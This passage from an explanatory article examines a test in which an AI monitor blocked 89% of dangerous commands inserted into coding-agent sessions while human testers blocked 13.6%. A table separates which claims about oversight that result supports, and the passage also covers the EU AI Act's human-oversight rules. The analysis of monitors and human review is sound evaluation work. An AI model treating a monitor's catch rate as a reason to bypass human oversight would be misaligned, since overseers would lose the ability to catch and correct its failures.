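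A later conceptual replication could take place in people's own projects, with the commands altered only on the screen so that nothing dangerous runs. It would also address a research gap, because *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that, as of October 2026, no study had examined how developers understand and decide on individual permission requests as they arise during work.

### From a test result to a claim about oversight

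Someone who reads that a monitor caught 89% and people caught 13.6% may conclude that people no longer need to review what agents do. Several separate claims lie between that result and that conclusion, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Where auto mode stands |
|---|---|---|
| This monitor beat these testers on these items | Verdicts from both sides on the same commands, with sound labels | Anthropic's counts support it |
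| It would beat similar testers on similar commands | Many different commands, chosen by a method that readers can check | Likely, but Anthropic hasn't published the number of commands |
| It recognises danger better than people can | People who know their job and have the same information, with false alarms counted on both sides | Untested |
| It makes ordinary coding safer than manual approval | Comparable sessions from real work | Some support from flagged sessions |
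| It is no worse than careful reviewers on high-stakes changes | A non-inferiority trial with such reviewers and such changes | Untested |
| It can replace human oversight | All of the above, and evidence that people can still notice and correct the monitor's failures | No catch rate can establish this alone |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a sentence template that helps researchers avoid claiming more than their evidence supports. They fill in the population, the comparison, the size of the effect and the period, then add that broader claims need more evidence. For Anthropic's trial, the result might read: "In a test environment in 2026, auto mode blocked 89% of the clearly dangerous commands inserted into coding sessions, while 1,053 paid testers who didn't know what was being measured blocked 13.6%. Claims about other people, commands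 or instructions need more evidence."

Anthropic's claims about auto mode vary in strength. In the summary at the top of the announcement, the company says only that auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review "in our testing". Further down, it says its research suggests that auto mode is safer than the way a typical user deals with prompts, which is a claim about everyday work and relies partly on the flagged sessions. One heading reads "Auto mode outperforms manual permissions on safety", with no mention of testing or typical users.

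Anthropic does not say that auto mode can replace a careful reviewer. In March, it warned users not to substitute auto mode for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. In its August announcement, it still advised users to review such changes personally, which is consistent with the lack of any test comparing auto mode with careful reviewers.

In an October update to the announcement, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several plans, but the announcement's data cover only Claude Code. An assistant that handles email or bookings may overstep in ways that have little in common with running a dangerous shell command, so the 89% is weak evidence of how well auto mode will work for those tasks.

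Oversight also involves more than approving commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites research that found experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than newcomers, but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of checking each step. A trial in which participants can only approve or deny would not measure this kind of supervision.

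European law treats oversight in this broader sense. Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in running critical infrastructure, so it won't cover most coding agents. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for signs of malfunction, stay aware that they may trust it too much, override its output and stop it.

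An AI monitor could help with some of this, for instance by drawing a person's attention to the few actions that need it. But a high catch rate doesn't show that anyone understands the system or could step in when the monitor fails. A permission prompt also doesn't guarantee effective oversight if the person answering approves nearly everything.
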